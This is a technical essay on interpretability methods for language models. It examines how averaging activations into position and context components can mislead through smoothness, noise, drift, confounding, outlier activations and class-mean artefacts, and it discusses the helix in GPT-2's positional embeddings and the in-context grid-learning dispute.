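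Song and Zhong prove a result of this kind for position components. Their Theorem 1 starts from the table of cosines between every pair of positions. Suppose the cosine changes gradually as either position moves along the text, and its rates of change are also bounded up to some order m. Then a combination of k slow cosine waves reproduces the table, with an error of at most

6/(8k)^m × (the largest rate of change of order m).

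The error is the operator norm of the difference between the two tables, divided by the number of positions. Doubling the number of waves reduces the bound by a factor of 2^m, so a very smooth table needs few waves. A table built from k waves has rank at most k, so smooth similarity between positions implies low rank and low frequency.

Song and Zhong present the theorem as an explanation of the geometry. It also means that the smoothness, the low rank and the spiral are not independent pieces of evidence, because someone who already knows that the similarity between positions varies smoothly learns nothing more from seeing the spiral.

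The spiral does not even establish smoothness in the theorem's sense, because PCA produces similar curves for a random walk, which changes direction at every step. With 512 unit vectors, the theorem gives a useful bound only if neighbouring vectors are about 1/512 apart, or a small multiple of that. The steps of a random walk of the same overall size are about 1/√512 ≈ 1/23, which is far too long.

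### Smoothness is not guaranteed

GPT-2 learned in training to give neighbouring positions, such as 200 and 201, similar vectors, although nothing in its design forces them to be similar. Its position components also vary more smoothly than the fixed sine and cosine waves that the original transformer used as position vectors, with more of their variation at low frequencies.

To measure this, Song and Zhong rewrote the table of cosines as a sum of waves in both directions. They squared the coefficients and calculated what fraction of the total came from the lowest frequencies. The results below are for the ten lowest. The last column, which Song and Zhong do not report, is roughly what this fraction would be if all position vectors were at right angles to each other.

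| Model and input | Positions in window | Share of ten lowest frequencies | Share for unrelated positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | 512 | 99.7% | 2% |
| GPT-2, computer code | 512 | 99.5% | 2% |
| BLOOM, random tokens | 512 | 95.6% | 2% |
| Small Shakespeare model, Wikipedia | 128 | 84.0% | 8% |
| BERT, computer code | 512 | 70.2% | 2% |
| Small addition model, sums | 33 | about 50% | 30% |

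The values near 100 per cent are weak evidence of smoothness, because a random walk produces them too. Its coefficients fall roughly as 1/k², so their squares fall as 1/k⁴, and the ten lowest frequencies account for about 99.9 per cent of the total. GPT-2's 99.7 per cent shows that nearby positions are similar, but not that its path is smoother than a random walk.

The lower values show that a transformer can do without smoothness. Song and Zhong trained the addition model on sums of numbers with five to ten digits, written as strings of characters. The table of cosines was visibly broken into blocks, and the result was similar with rotary position encoding. Unrelated positions would give a share of 30 per cent, because ten frequencies are almost a third of those available in a window of 33 positions, so the model's share of 50 per cent isn't far above that baseline.

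A plausible reason for the difference is that moving a sentence by one place in a document barely changes its meaning, whereas moving a digit by one place changes its value tenfold. Song and Zhong suggest that the lack of smoothness also limits what the model can do. It solved more than 99 per cent of sums of the lengths it had trained on, but only 33 per cent of those with one-digit numbers and 8 to 11 per cent with two to four digits. This is weak evidence for their explanation, since the model may have failed simply because it had never seen such short sums.

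BLOOM's curve is smooth on random tokens, which have no grammar or topic, so the smoothness cannot come from regularities in the texts used for averaging. BLOOM's distance penalty may be responsible for some of it, but that cannot explain the smooth curve in GPT-2, which has no such penalty.

The attention scores in GPT-2 are also smooth. The ten lowest frequencies make up 99.9 per cent of the position–position term and 91.2 per cent of the full score. However, 84 of those 91 percentage points come from the lowest coefficient, which represents the average score. Adding a constant to every score does not change attention, so the other coefficients are a better measure of how smooth the attention pattern is, and the low frequencies make up only about 45 per cent of their total.

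### The helix in GPT-2's position vectors

GPT-2 also allows a check without averaging over texts, because its 1,024 learned position vectors can be read directly from the model. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted them with PCA and found a helix, a curve that winds around an axis like a spring. Across four GPT-2 models from OpenAI and five from Stanford, the helix was clear in all but OpenAI's largest, where it was weak. In OpenAI's smallest, three dimensions accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

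The first three components' 90 per cent share of the variance is weak evidence of structure beyond smoothness, since the first three components of a random walk explain 83 per cent. The winding is stronger evidence, because a helix with several turns needs two components of the same frequency, a quarter of a period apart, and the components of a random walk all have different frequencies. Yedidia also mentions Lukas Finnveden's earlier observation, which does not depend on PCA, that the cosine similarity between position vectors rises and falls periodically with distance. In a random walk, similarity falls steadily with distance. GPT-2's position vectors therefore seem to have some such structure, although Yedidia judged the shapes by eye and did not compare them with a null model.

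Readers of the post suggested how a helix might be useful. If the vector for position t contains (cos ωt, sin ωt), rotating this pair by the angle −ωN gives the pair for position t − N. The same rotation works for every t, so an attention head could use one fixed matrix to attend to the token N positions back. Positions on a straight line would allow the same with a fixed shift, but a line with 1,024 well-separated points would have to be long. Layer normalisation largely removes differences in vector length, which may favour a curve that stays close to the origin. Position along the helix's axis would then distinguish points on different turns. The plots do not test these hypotheses about why training might produce a helix.

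In the OpenAI models, roughly the first hundred positions deviate from the helix. They are further apart than later positions and lie partly in other dimensions. Excluding them substantially increases the share of variance that three dimensions explain in these models, but hardly changes it in the Stanford models. The spacing of points along the curve reveals this difference, but the existence of a smooth curve alone would not.

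### Comparing with equally smooth data

Comparing the position components with surrogate data, random sequences matched only for smoothness, is a better test than looking for a spiral. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed this approach for recordings from many neurons. They generated random data with the same basic correlations over time, between neurons and between experimental conditions, then tested whether these correlations alone could account for the patterns in the real recordings.

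For positions, a modified random walk from Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein would be a reasonable start:

x_t = (1 − α) x_{t−1} + random step.

With α = 0 this is the ordinary random walk, and with α = 1 the vectors are independent. For values in between, once the process has settled, the correlation between vectors d positions apart is (1 − α)^d, so α = 0.01 gives 0.99 for neighbours and 0.37 for positions 100 apart. The similarity between real position components may decay quickly in some directions and slowly in others, in which case the surrogate should combine several values of α.

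One would fit the decay to the model's position components, generate perhaps 1,000 surrogate sequences from that fit with the same number of positions and dimensions, and apply the same PCA to each. The results should be compared with a number rather than by eye. For the helix, this could be how much similarity rises again at larger distances. If the rise in GPT-2 is larger than in 95 per cent of the surrogates, smoothness alone is an unlikely explanation.

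What the test can show depends on which properties of the real data the surrogates match. Shuffling the order of the position vectors destroys their smoothness, so any gradual sequence would pass a test against shuffled surrogates. Surrogates that reproduce the full table of dot products would have exactly the same PCA plot as the real data, so no sequence could pass.

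## Factors that come from the sample: noise, drift, confounding and outliers

The position and context components are averages over a finite sample of texts, so they contain everything that the averaged tokens share. Part of this may be position or topic, but the rest can come from chance, slow change within each text, the words that particular texts use, or a few very large activations. All four can occur even if the network does not represent position or topic, and each needs a different control.

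### Noise

Suppose the activations from C sequences of T tokens each are independent random vectors. An average of T such vectors has 1/T of their variance, so the sequence averages still differ slightly. The context component therefore accounts for (C − 1)/(CT − 1) of the total variance, or about 1/T, which is 0.2 per cent for 512-token sequences. The position component accounts for about 1/C, which is 0.016 per cent for 6,400 sequences but 1.6 per cent for the 64 passages that Ning and colleagues averaged.

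Noise matters more when texts are short. For the table of four random digits, the formula gives the context component a third of the variance on average, and for ten-token sentences it gives 10 per cent. If a part of the activation that is constant within each sequence accounts for a share s of the variance, the expected measurement is s + (1 − s)/T, where T is the number of tokens per sequence. A measured share of 15 per cent in ten-token sentences therefore corresponds to a true share of about 5.6 per cent.

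The control is to randomly reassign the tokens to sequences, keeping each token at its position, and repeat the decomposition. Any context component that remains is noise. Split-half estimates remove the bias this noise causes.

Noise has a larger effect on the relative norm because it is a ratio of lengths, not squared lengths. Along a single direction, 6,400 sequences of pure noise give position a relative norm of 1/80 = 0.0125. This agrees with the 0.012 that Song and Zhong measured for BLOOM at layer 0, before position has any effect. Noise can also explain the higher value of 0.038 for Llama 2, since the operator norm is taken along the direction where the noise happens to be largest. If the word vectors spread evenly over 2,000 directions, the expected value is about 0.037.

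### Drift within a text

Random reassignment is too lenient a control if neighbouring tokens have similar activations, because it destroys this similarity too. Consider one coordinate x of the activation that changes gradually along the text:

x_t = φ x_{t−1} + random step.

This is the modified random walk from the discussion of surrogate data, with φ = 1 − α, so tokens k places apart have a correlation of φ^k. The coordinate fluctuates around the same mean in every sequence, so no sequence has a fixed topic.

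The variance of a sequence's average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of tokens, divided by T². Each token has a variance of σ², and there are T − k pairs at distance k, each counted twice. Dividing by σ² gives the context component's share of the variance:

share = (1/T) [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/T) φ^k], with k running from 1 to T − 1.

Summing the series gives

share = (1/T) [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ) − 2φ(1 − φ^T)/(T(1 − φ)²)].

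For φ = 0.9 and T = 512, the two terms in the bracket are 19 and 0.35, so the share is 18.65/512, or 3.6 per cent.

| Correlation of neighbouring tokens | Context share, T = 512 | Context share, T = 4,096 | Correlation 400 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.6% | 0.5% | less than 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 31% | 4.7% | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 85% | 37% | 0.67 |

When the correlation between adjacent tokens is 0.99, averaging 512 tokens reduces the variance about as much as averaging three independent ones. The average therefore mostly reflects how that particular text happened to drift.

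Two controls follow from the table. One is to use longer texts, since the share due to drift eventually falls in proportion to 1/T while the share due to a fixed topic settles at a constant. The other is to average the first and last quarters of each text separately and take the dot product of the two averages. For φ = 0.99 and T = 512, drift then contributes 2.4 per cent of a token's variance instead of 31 per cent, while a fixed topic would still contribute its full share. Splitting each text into odd and even tokens would not help, because every token has a close neighbour in the other half. Drift that is slow relative to the length of the text, as in the last row of the table, is hard to distinguish from a fixed topic by any of these methods.

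Activations in real models appear to contain both. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the autocorrelation of activations (the average dot product between centred activations a given number of tokens apart) in five models from the Gemma 2, Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. In deeper layers, the autocorrelation fell more slowly with distance and levelled off at a higher plateau. The slow fall is drift, but the plateau comes from something that stays constant throughout a sequence, which a process like the one above cannot produce.

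The formula for the share still holds if the measured autocorrelation replaces φ^k, provided that the autocorrelation at each distance is the same throughout the text. The size of the context component therefore depends largely on the sum of the autocorrelations over all distances. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that this sum rises roughly steadily with depth, so a context component that grows from layer to layer does not by itself show that the network is identifying the topic.

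Cagnetta and Acevedo also shuffled the tokens within each sequence to check that features with long runs of activity were not just frequent ones. Only the constant part of the autocorrelation remained. Shuffling is enough for that check, but it cannot separate drift from a fixed topic because it leaves every sequence's average unchanged. For example, a drifting series with φ = 0.99 and 512 tokens would have an autocorrelation of about 0.31 at every distance after shuffling.

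Even a genuine plateau in the autocorrelation may not reflect a topic. Before training, a small transformer in the same study had a completely flat autocorrelation because its attention was spread almost evenly over the text. Suppose a head outputs the average of all tokens so far, and the tokens are independent noise with variance 1. The average of the first 100 tokens and the average of the first 500 share 100 tokens, so their expected product is 100/(100 × 500) = 1/500. The result is the same if the first average covers 200 or 300 tokens instead of 100. Untrained networks and random tokens are useful comparisons because neither involves a learned topic.

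The rate of drift is not constant either. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the autocorrelation of activations depended on position in the text as well as on the distance between tokens. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew steadily with position. Neither effect appeared in surrogate data whose statistics did not change with position. The previous 500 activations accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance of the next one, though 500 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would account for about 12 per cent by chance.

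These findings matter for methods that assume a constant topic. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, assumes that high-level content is the same at every token of a sequence. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the signal along a feature's direction faded over later tokens, though more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Assuming a constant topic seems reasonable for a paragraph but doubtful for a long document.

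### Words that differ between topics and positions

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1 for word A and 0 for word B, whatever the topic. Word A makes up 80 per cent of the words in sport texts and 20 per cent of those in law texts, so the coordinate averages 0.8 for sport and 0.2 for law. With equally many words from each topic, the overall mean is 0.5 and the topic components are 0.3 and −0.3. Topic then accounts for 0.09 of a total variance of 0.25, or 36 per cent, even though the coordinate depends only on the word.

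Statisticians call this confounding. More texts would not help, because they would only make the estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 more precise. Split-half estimation would not help either, since the words differ between topics in both halves. Comparing the same word across topics controls for the confounding. Word A has an activation of 1 in both topics and word B has 0 in both, so topic has no effect.

The problem arises because the design is unbalanced. In a balanced design, every combination of word and topic occurs equally often, so each topic has the same mixture of words. A researcher can create balance by sampling the same number of tokens for each combination, or by averaging within each combination and then weighting these averages equally. In the example, the second method gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for both topics. Neither method works for a word that occurs in only one topic, such as "goalkeeper"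 if it never appears in a law text, because there is no second topic in which to compare it.

When both factors have real effects, an unbalanced design makes their shares of the variance depend on the order of fitting. Suppose word A and the sport topic each add 1 to the activation, with the same word frequencies as before. The average activation is then 1.8 for sport and 0.2 for law. If the researcher fits topic first, topic accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 out of a total variance of 0.8.

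| Design and order | Share of topic | Share of word |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, topic first | 80% | 20% |
| Unbalanced, word first | 20% | 80% |
| Balanced, either order | 50% | 50% |

The factor fitted first receives all the variance that the two could explain equally well, here 60 per cent of the total. Both results correctly describe the same data. A report of a single share should therefore state the fitting order, or give each factor's share when it is fitted last.

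Song and Zhong's complete table is balanced, so the order of fitting sequence and position does not matter. But they leave out the word, which is not balanced with respect to either factor, so vocabulary can contribute to the context components at every layer, not only at layer 0. Whether this is an error depends on the claim. A probe could use the difference between 0.8 and 0.2 to guess the topic, but the difference does not show that the network has combined the words into a representation of the topic.

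Position has the same problem because texts open differently from how they continue. A news report may begin with a place and a date, and an encyclopedia article usually begins with the name of its subject. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for the capitalized token "The" and 0 for every other token. If "The" makes up 30 per cent of first tokens and 1 per cent of later ones, the first position has a component of about 0.29 in that coordinate, even if the network has no information about position.

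One control is to start each sequence at a random point in a document, so that every position has the same mixture of words on average. Using random tokens, as Song and Zhong did for BLOOM, also ensures this, but networks may behave unusually on such input.

### One corpus is not enough

The choice of corpus can even change a component's direction, because components are deviations from the corpus average. Suppose the average activation is (4, 0) for football texts, (−4, 0) for law texts and (4, 2) for rugby texts. In a corpus of football and law, the overall mean is (0, 0), so the football component is (4, 0), which separates sport from law. In a corpus of football and rugby, the mean is (4, 1), so the football component is (0, −1), which separates football from rugby. The two components are at right angles, although the network and the football texts are the same.

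An early example of this came from work on single neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear but wrong interpretation of the neuron.

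Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the search with 25 neurons and four datasets containing about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators judged whether each set of ten top sentences shared a pattern. They agreed that there was one for 80 per cent of the neurons, compared with 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. But the figure for random directions was 82 per cent, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

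Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and a linear classifier could tell most of the datasets apart. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from different regions in different datasets. Sentences close together in this space also tend to have similar meanings, so almost any direction has top sentences with something in common.

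Some directions did generalise. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, but of only 1.9 per cent in all four. The 1.9 per cent is still far above chance, which is 1.7 per cent for a single dataset and much lower for four. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, and this advice applies equally to averages.

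Song and Zhong used several corpora, and some of their results differ between them. At layer 8 of GPT-2, the relative norm of the positional component is 0.97 on OpenWebText and 0.98 on WikiText but 0.49 on computer code. The estimated number of positional dimensions is about 10 for all three. The component's low dimension is therefore a more general finding than its size. A stricter test would estimate the position and context directions on one corpus and measure how much variance they explain on another.

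### One enormous token

A few extreme activations can dominate an average, and centring then spreads their effect to every other token. Suppose the first of 512 tokens always has a component of 1,000 along a direction u, and the others have none. The mean along u is 1,000/512 ≈ 1.95. Subtracting it leaves 998.05 at the first position and changes the component at every other position from 0 to −1.95.

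This shift makes unrelated positions look similar. Suppose the position vectors of two later tokens have length 2 and are at right angles to each other and to u. Centring adds −1.95 along u to both, raising the cosine between them from 0 to 3.81/(4 + 3.81) ≈ 0.49.

The stable rank is even more sensitive, because its denominator is the variance along the first principal direction. The single outlier contributes about 998,000 to the sum of squares, while 511 vectors of length 2 contribute 2,044, so the stable rank is about 1.002. Without the outlier, it would be 510 if those 511 vectors were all at right angles to one another.

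An outlier that is the same in every text does not affect the context components, since it changes every sequence's average and the overall mean by the same amount. But if only half of the texts contain the outlier, the context components form two clusters, 1.95 apart along u, which would look like two topics.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries of the vectors in many language models are thousands of times larger than typical ones. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest entry in a middle layer was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. These entries always occurred in the same two coordinates and had nearly the same values in every text. They were not measurement errors, because setting four of them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text. Replacing them with their average values left perplexity on Wikipedia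 text unchanged at 5.47.

These tokens usually attract a large share of attention even when their meaning is irrelevant, so researchers call them attention sinks. Although Song and Zhong dropped the first token, the stable rank of their Llama 2 position components is still between 1.00 and 1.05 in most of the layers they list.

### A possible explanation for Llama 2

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, dropping the first token removes only one of two outliers. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the other at the first full stop or line break in the text. *House of Cards* (2024) confirms this and shows that the second outlier remains when a special start token precedes the text. GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token, which is consistent with the stable rank of about 1.9 that Song and Zhong measured for GPT-2 after dropping that token.

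The first full stop comes at a different place in each text, so averaging over texts spreads the second outlier over many positions. Suppose each token has a 1 in 20 chance of being a full stop or a line break. An outlier of length 3,000 then falls on the first remaining token in 5 per cent of texts, which adds 150 to the average there, and on the next token in 4.75 per cent, which adds 142. The contributions shrink at later positions, but they all point in the same direction, so the position components have a stable rank close to 1 even without a spike at any fixed position.

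A rough calculation supports this. If the second outlier dominates both norms, its length cancels and the squared relative norm of position is approximately Σ P_t² − 1/T, where P_t is the fraction of texts whose first full stop or line break is at position t. If each token has a 1 in 20 chance of being a full stop or line break, the relative norm is 0.15. If the chance is 1 in 10, it is 0.23. In most layers, Song and Zhong's values are about 0.15 on web text and 0.22 on computer code, where line breaks come early. These values also change little from layer to layer, as expected if the residual stream carries a constant vector forward. If Song and Zhong had included the first token, the relative norm would have been about 0.7.

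WikiText fits less well. Its values start at 0.06, which would require the first full stop or line break to come after about 90 tokens on average. The layer numbers also fit poorly, because the outliers appear at layer 2, but Song and Zhong's table already has a stable rank of 1.00 in the column for layer 1. However, the table has only 13 columns for a 32-layer model, so the columns may be a selection from the whole depth. The abrupt change in the last column would then match the disappearance of the outliers near the end of the network.

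None of these papers tests the explanation on averaged position vectors, so it remains unproven. A real positional signal along a single direction could also give a stable rank near 1. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 would be a good test because its massive activations occur only at the first token. If the explanation is correct, dropping that token should raise the stable rank well above 1.

A low stable rank is compatible with the rank estimate of 8 to 11 for the same vectors, because that estimate also includes directions with little variance. The Llama 2 vectors could have one direction with very large variance, caused by the outliers, and several with much less variance that carry position.

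Researchers understand how the outliers arise better than why they do. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early blocks, usually MLPs, that respond strongly to a particular direction in their input. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention always transforms it the same way, pushing it towards this direction. In the smaller Llama 2, 99.65 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced an outlier when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single coordinate of the MLP's input determines whether a token produces an outlier.

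Whether these outliers cause attention sinks is disputed. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that they do, because they make the first token's vector almost identical in every text. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with an extra normalisation step that reduced the largest entry from 3,818 to 520, and the measured frequency of sinks hardly changed (46.0 to 44.7 per cent). *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also found that changing the architecture could reduce the largest values by 60 per cent without reducing the attention on the first token. Sinks can therefore exist without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) lists several proposed functions of sinks, including absorbing surplus attention and preventing the vectors of different tokens from becoming too alike.

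For averages, where the outliers are matters more than why they exist. In Mistral-7B and the largest Llama 2, they also occur at commas and at words such as "and" and "of", so dropping a fixed position is not enough. A better control is to plot the length of every activation, exclude tokens whose activations are more than, say, ten times the median length, and report the results with and without these tokens. Excluding tokens leaves gaps in the table of sequences and positions, which makes the design unbalanced, so the researcher should fit position and context together instead of taking simple averages.

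## Class averages that mislead: structure no single activation has

The average of a large, balanced sample without outliers can still fail to describe any activation in it. Suppose one coordinate of the activation starts at 0 in each text and switches to 1 when the text first names its main subject. If each text has four tokens and the coordinate switches at most once, there are five possible sequences of values.

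| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at position 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch at position 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Switch at position 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Switch at position 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| No switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The coordinate is always 0 or 1, but the averages in the bottom row rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.8. In longer texts, if the switch is equally likely at every position, the averages form a smooth ramp, although the coordinate in each text jumps directly from 0 to 1.

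### One third each

For long texts, let t run from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last, and let s be the point where a given text switches. The coordinate x is 0 before s and 1 from s onwards. A fraction t of the texts has switched by point t, so the average there is t. A text that switches at s has the value 1 for the remaining fraction 1 − s, so its own average is 1 − s. The overall mean is ½, which gives

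- pos_t = t − ½,
- ctx_s = ½ − s,
- resid = x − ½ − t + s.

Both t and s are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the position and context components each have a variance of 1/12. The coordinate is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its total variance is 1/4. This leaves 1/12 for the residual, so position, context and residual each account for one third of the variance.

The network only registers whether one event has happened, but a researcher who saw these shares might conclude that it tracks position, recognises topics and combines the two. The position component reflects how many texts have switched by a given point, and the context component reflects how early a text switched. Without the residual, the components sum to ½ + t − s, a ramp with the same slope in every text. For a text that switches at s = 0.9, this ramp starts at −0.4, a value the coordinate never takes.

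The spread of the individual values would reveal the mistake. Halfway through, the average is 0.5 whether every text ramps or every text switches, but the individual values lie close to 0.5 if the texts ramp and are all 0 or 1 if they switch. In the switching case, their variance at point t is t(1 − t), which is largest in the middle and zero at both ends. More texts or split-half estimates would not reveal the mistake, because the ramp is a correct average.

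Averaging again after lining up the texts at their switches keeps a step sharp. It is safer to locate each switch from the text itself, here at the first mention of the subject, because lining the texts up at the largest jump in the activation would create an apparent step even from pure noise.

### Ramps and steps in neurons

Neuroscientists have argued about the same ambiguity. When a monkey judges which way moving dots are going, the average firing rate of neurons in one part of the parietal cortex, taken over many trials, rises gradually. Many researchers took this to mean that the neurons add up evidence. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted a ramp model and a step model to individual trials and found that the step model described most of the neurons better.

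Shadlen and colleagues replied in 2016 that this conclusion rested on doubtful assumptions about when evidence accumulates, and that the step model explained other data less well. Latimer and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that the step model gave a better statistical description of these recordings. In 2019, Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues made the ramp model more flexible, and it then described about as many neurons as the step model did.

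In neurons, it is hard to tell whether structure in an average also appears in single trials, because each trial contains only a limited number of brief spikes from which researchers must infer the firing rate. They can read a language model's activation exactly at every token, so they can check individual texts for that structure.

### Averages that lie off a curve

Averages can also mislead when activations lie on a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, similar to the weekday circle that researchers have found in language models. Their mean is the centre, 1 away from every day. The mean of Monday to Friday lies 0.36 from the centre, towards Wednesday, and the mean of Saturday and Sunday lies 0.90 from the centre on the opposite side. The difference between the two means looks like a direction for "weekend", even though the network only arranges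 the days in a circle. If someone sets an activation to the Monday-to-Friday mean, the network receives a vector it never produces, since even the nearest day is 0.64 away.

An average can also hide a factor that the network does have. The recurrent network mentioned earlier stores token position in concentric shells. If its activations were spread evenly over all directions on each shell, every position component would be zero, even though the length of a single activation would determine the position.

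### A grid of words

Class averages are also central to a recent dispute about what language models learn from a prompt. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee et al., 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. A random walk on the grid then generated texts in which each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, predicted the next word from these texts without being shown the grid.

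Accuracy here means the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours, and it rose as the text grew longer. Park and colleagues also averaged each word's layer 26 activations over the most recent 50 tokens and applied PCA to the 16 averages. After enough text, plotting the averages on the first two components reproduced the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. The same method also recovered ring and honeycomb arrangements.

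To measure this without a plot, they added up the squared distances between the averages of neighbouring words. This sum, called the Dirichlet energy, fell as the text got longer and was lowest shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph and that this lets it make valid predictions.

They considered whether the model might be copying neighbours from earlier in the text. As a baseline, they calculated how often a given word would already have appeared. On a grid of 25 words, a perfect copier that needs one earlier occurrence would reach 98 per cent after 100 tokens. The model improved far more slowly, first gradually and then faster, which rules out perfect copying but not a copying mechanism that becomes more reliable with repetition.

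### The case for induction circuits

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) reproduced the grid in the same model and proposed such a mechanism. The induction heads described earlier depend on previous-token heads, which copy information about each token into the next one, and together they form an induction circuit. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. Consecutive words in the random walk are always neighbours, so this prediction is always a valid step and the circuit does not need to represent the whole grid.

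Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behaved like each type on repeated random tokens, then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the word averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Remains |
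| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disappears |

Guessing randomly among the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.19, since a word has three neighbours on average. Without the induction heads, accuracy still improved as the text grew longer, but without the previous-token heads it stopped improving.

In the fourth row, the model lost more than half of its accuracy while the grid remained, so the grid is not sufficient for the task. Arditi infers from the last row that previous-token heads produce the grid as a by-product of collecting the information that induction needs. The ablations are consistent with this, but switching off a head removes everything it does, so they do not show what would happen if only the grid were missing.

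### Why one round of mixing draws a grid

Arditi supported the by-product explanation with a model that has no attention, training or text. Each place i on the grid received a random vector e_i with 4,096 entries. PCA of these 16 vectors showed a shapeless cloud. Arditi then added to each vector the mean of its neighbours,

ẽ_i = e_i + (1/n_i) Σ e_j, summed over the n_i neighbours j of place i,

and PCA of the new vectors showed a clear grid.

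To see why, consider one entry of the vectors. It assigns a number to each of the 16 places, and these numbers are a sum of patterns, some smooth and some jagged. Random vectors contain every pattern in roughly equal amounts, so no pattern stands out. Mixing changes the amounts:

- In a chessboard pattern of 1 and −1, all the neighbours of a place have the opposite sign. Adding their mean gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the pattern vanishes.
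- In a rise from left to right, with −3, −1, 1 and 3 in the four columns, neighbours have similar values. The first place in the second row has the value −3, and its neighbours have −3, −3 and −1. Adding their mean of −2.33 gives −5.33, which is nearly double. Over the whole grid, the variance of this pattern grows about threefold.

The smoothest pattern gives every place the same value, but centring removes it. The first two principal components are therefore the next smoothest patterns, one rising from left to right and the other from top to bottom. A word's scores on them are roughly its column and row, so plotting one score against the other reproduces the grid. PCA of sequences that change gradually puts slow waves first for the same reason.

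In 4,096 dimensions, the random vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. If they were exactly so, the two smooth patterns would account for about 37 per cent of the variance after mixing, compared with 13 per cent for two typical patterns before mixing. Most of the variance therefore lies outside the plot, even in the artificial example.

The initial vectors also matter. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the usual weekday circle still occupied the first two components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Neighbour mixing could explain this. It would strengthen the new ring, but the weekday circle would still come first if it had much more variance to begin with.

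### What the network mixes and what the analyst averages

Arditi's formula combines two operations, and the network performs only one of them, the mixing. If a previous-token head copies its input unchanged, each "apple" activation contains only one neighbour. The activation is apple + bird when "apple" follows "bird", and apple + house when it follows "house".

If "apple" follows "bird" half of the time and "house" the other half, an analyst who averages the activations for "apple" gets the class mean apple + ½ bird + ½ house. This vector contains the whole neighbourhood of "apple", but no single activation does. Without mixing, the class means would be the original random vectors, and averaging could not produce a grid.

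Arditi plotted 200 single activations from Llama in the same plane as the class means. Activations for the same word formed separate clusters depending on the word before it. When "math" followed "plane", its activations tended to lie between the averages for the two words, as the mixing hypothesis predicts. A single activation thus reflects one edge of the grid, and the full grid appears only when many activations are combined.

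Like averaging by word, PCA pools data, so it would favour the same smooth patterns even if one applied it directly to the sums of neighbouring pairs. In the artificial example, the first two components would account for about 26 per cent of the variance without averaging, compared with 37 per cent with it. Averaging makes the grid clearer, but the similarity between neighbours comes from the network.

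The formula's mixing is much simpler than a real network's. An attention head multiplies the copied vector by a matrix that discards most of its dimensions, and later heads and MLPs transform the result further. Arditi's example shows that neighbour mixing is enough to produce a grid, but it doesn't rule out other contributions to the grid in Llama.

### Why the grid appears late

The grid appears much later than it should if mixing by previous-token heads were the whole explanation. These heads work from the second token onwards, so the grid should appear as soon as each word has occurred a few times. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) saw only part of a ring after 200 tokens and a clear ring after 1,400. Arditi lists the delay as an open problem.

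The delay must come from a change in the activations, not from the averaging. Once a text was long enough, Park and colleagues always averaged over its last 50 tokens, so a later average used no more data than an earlier one.

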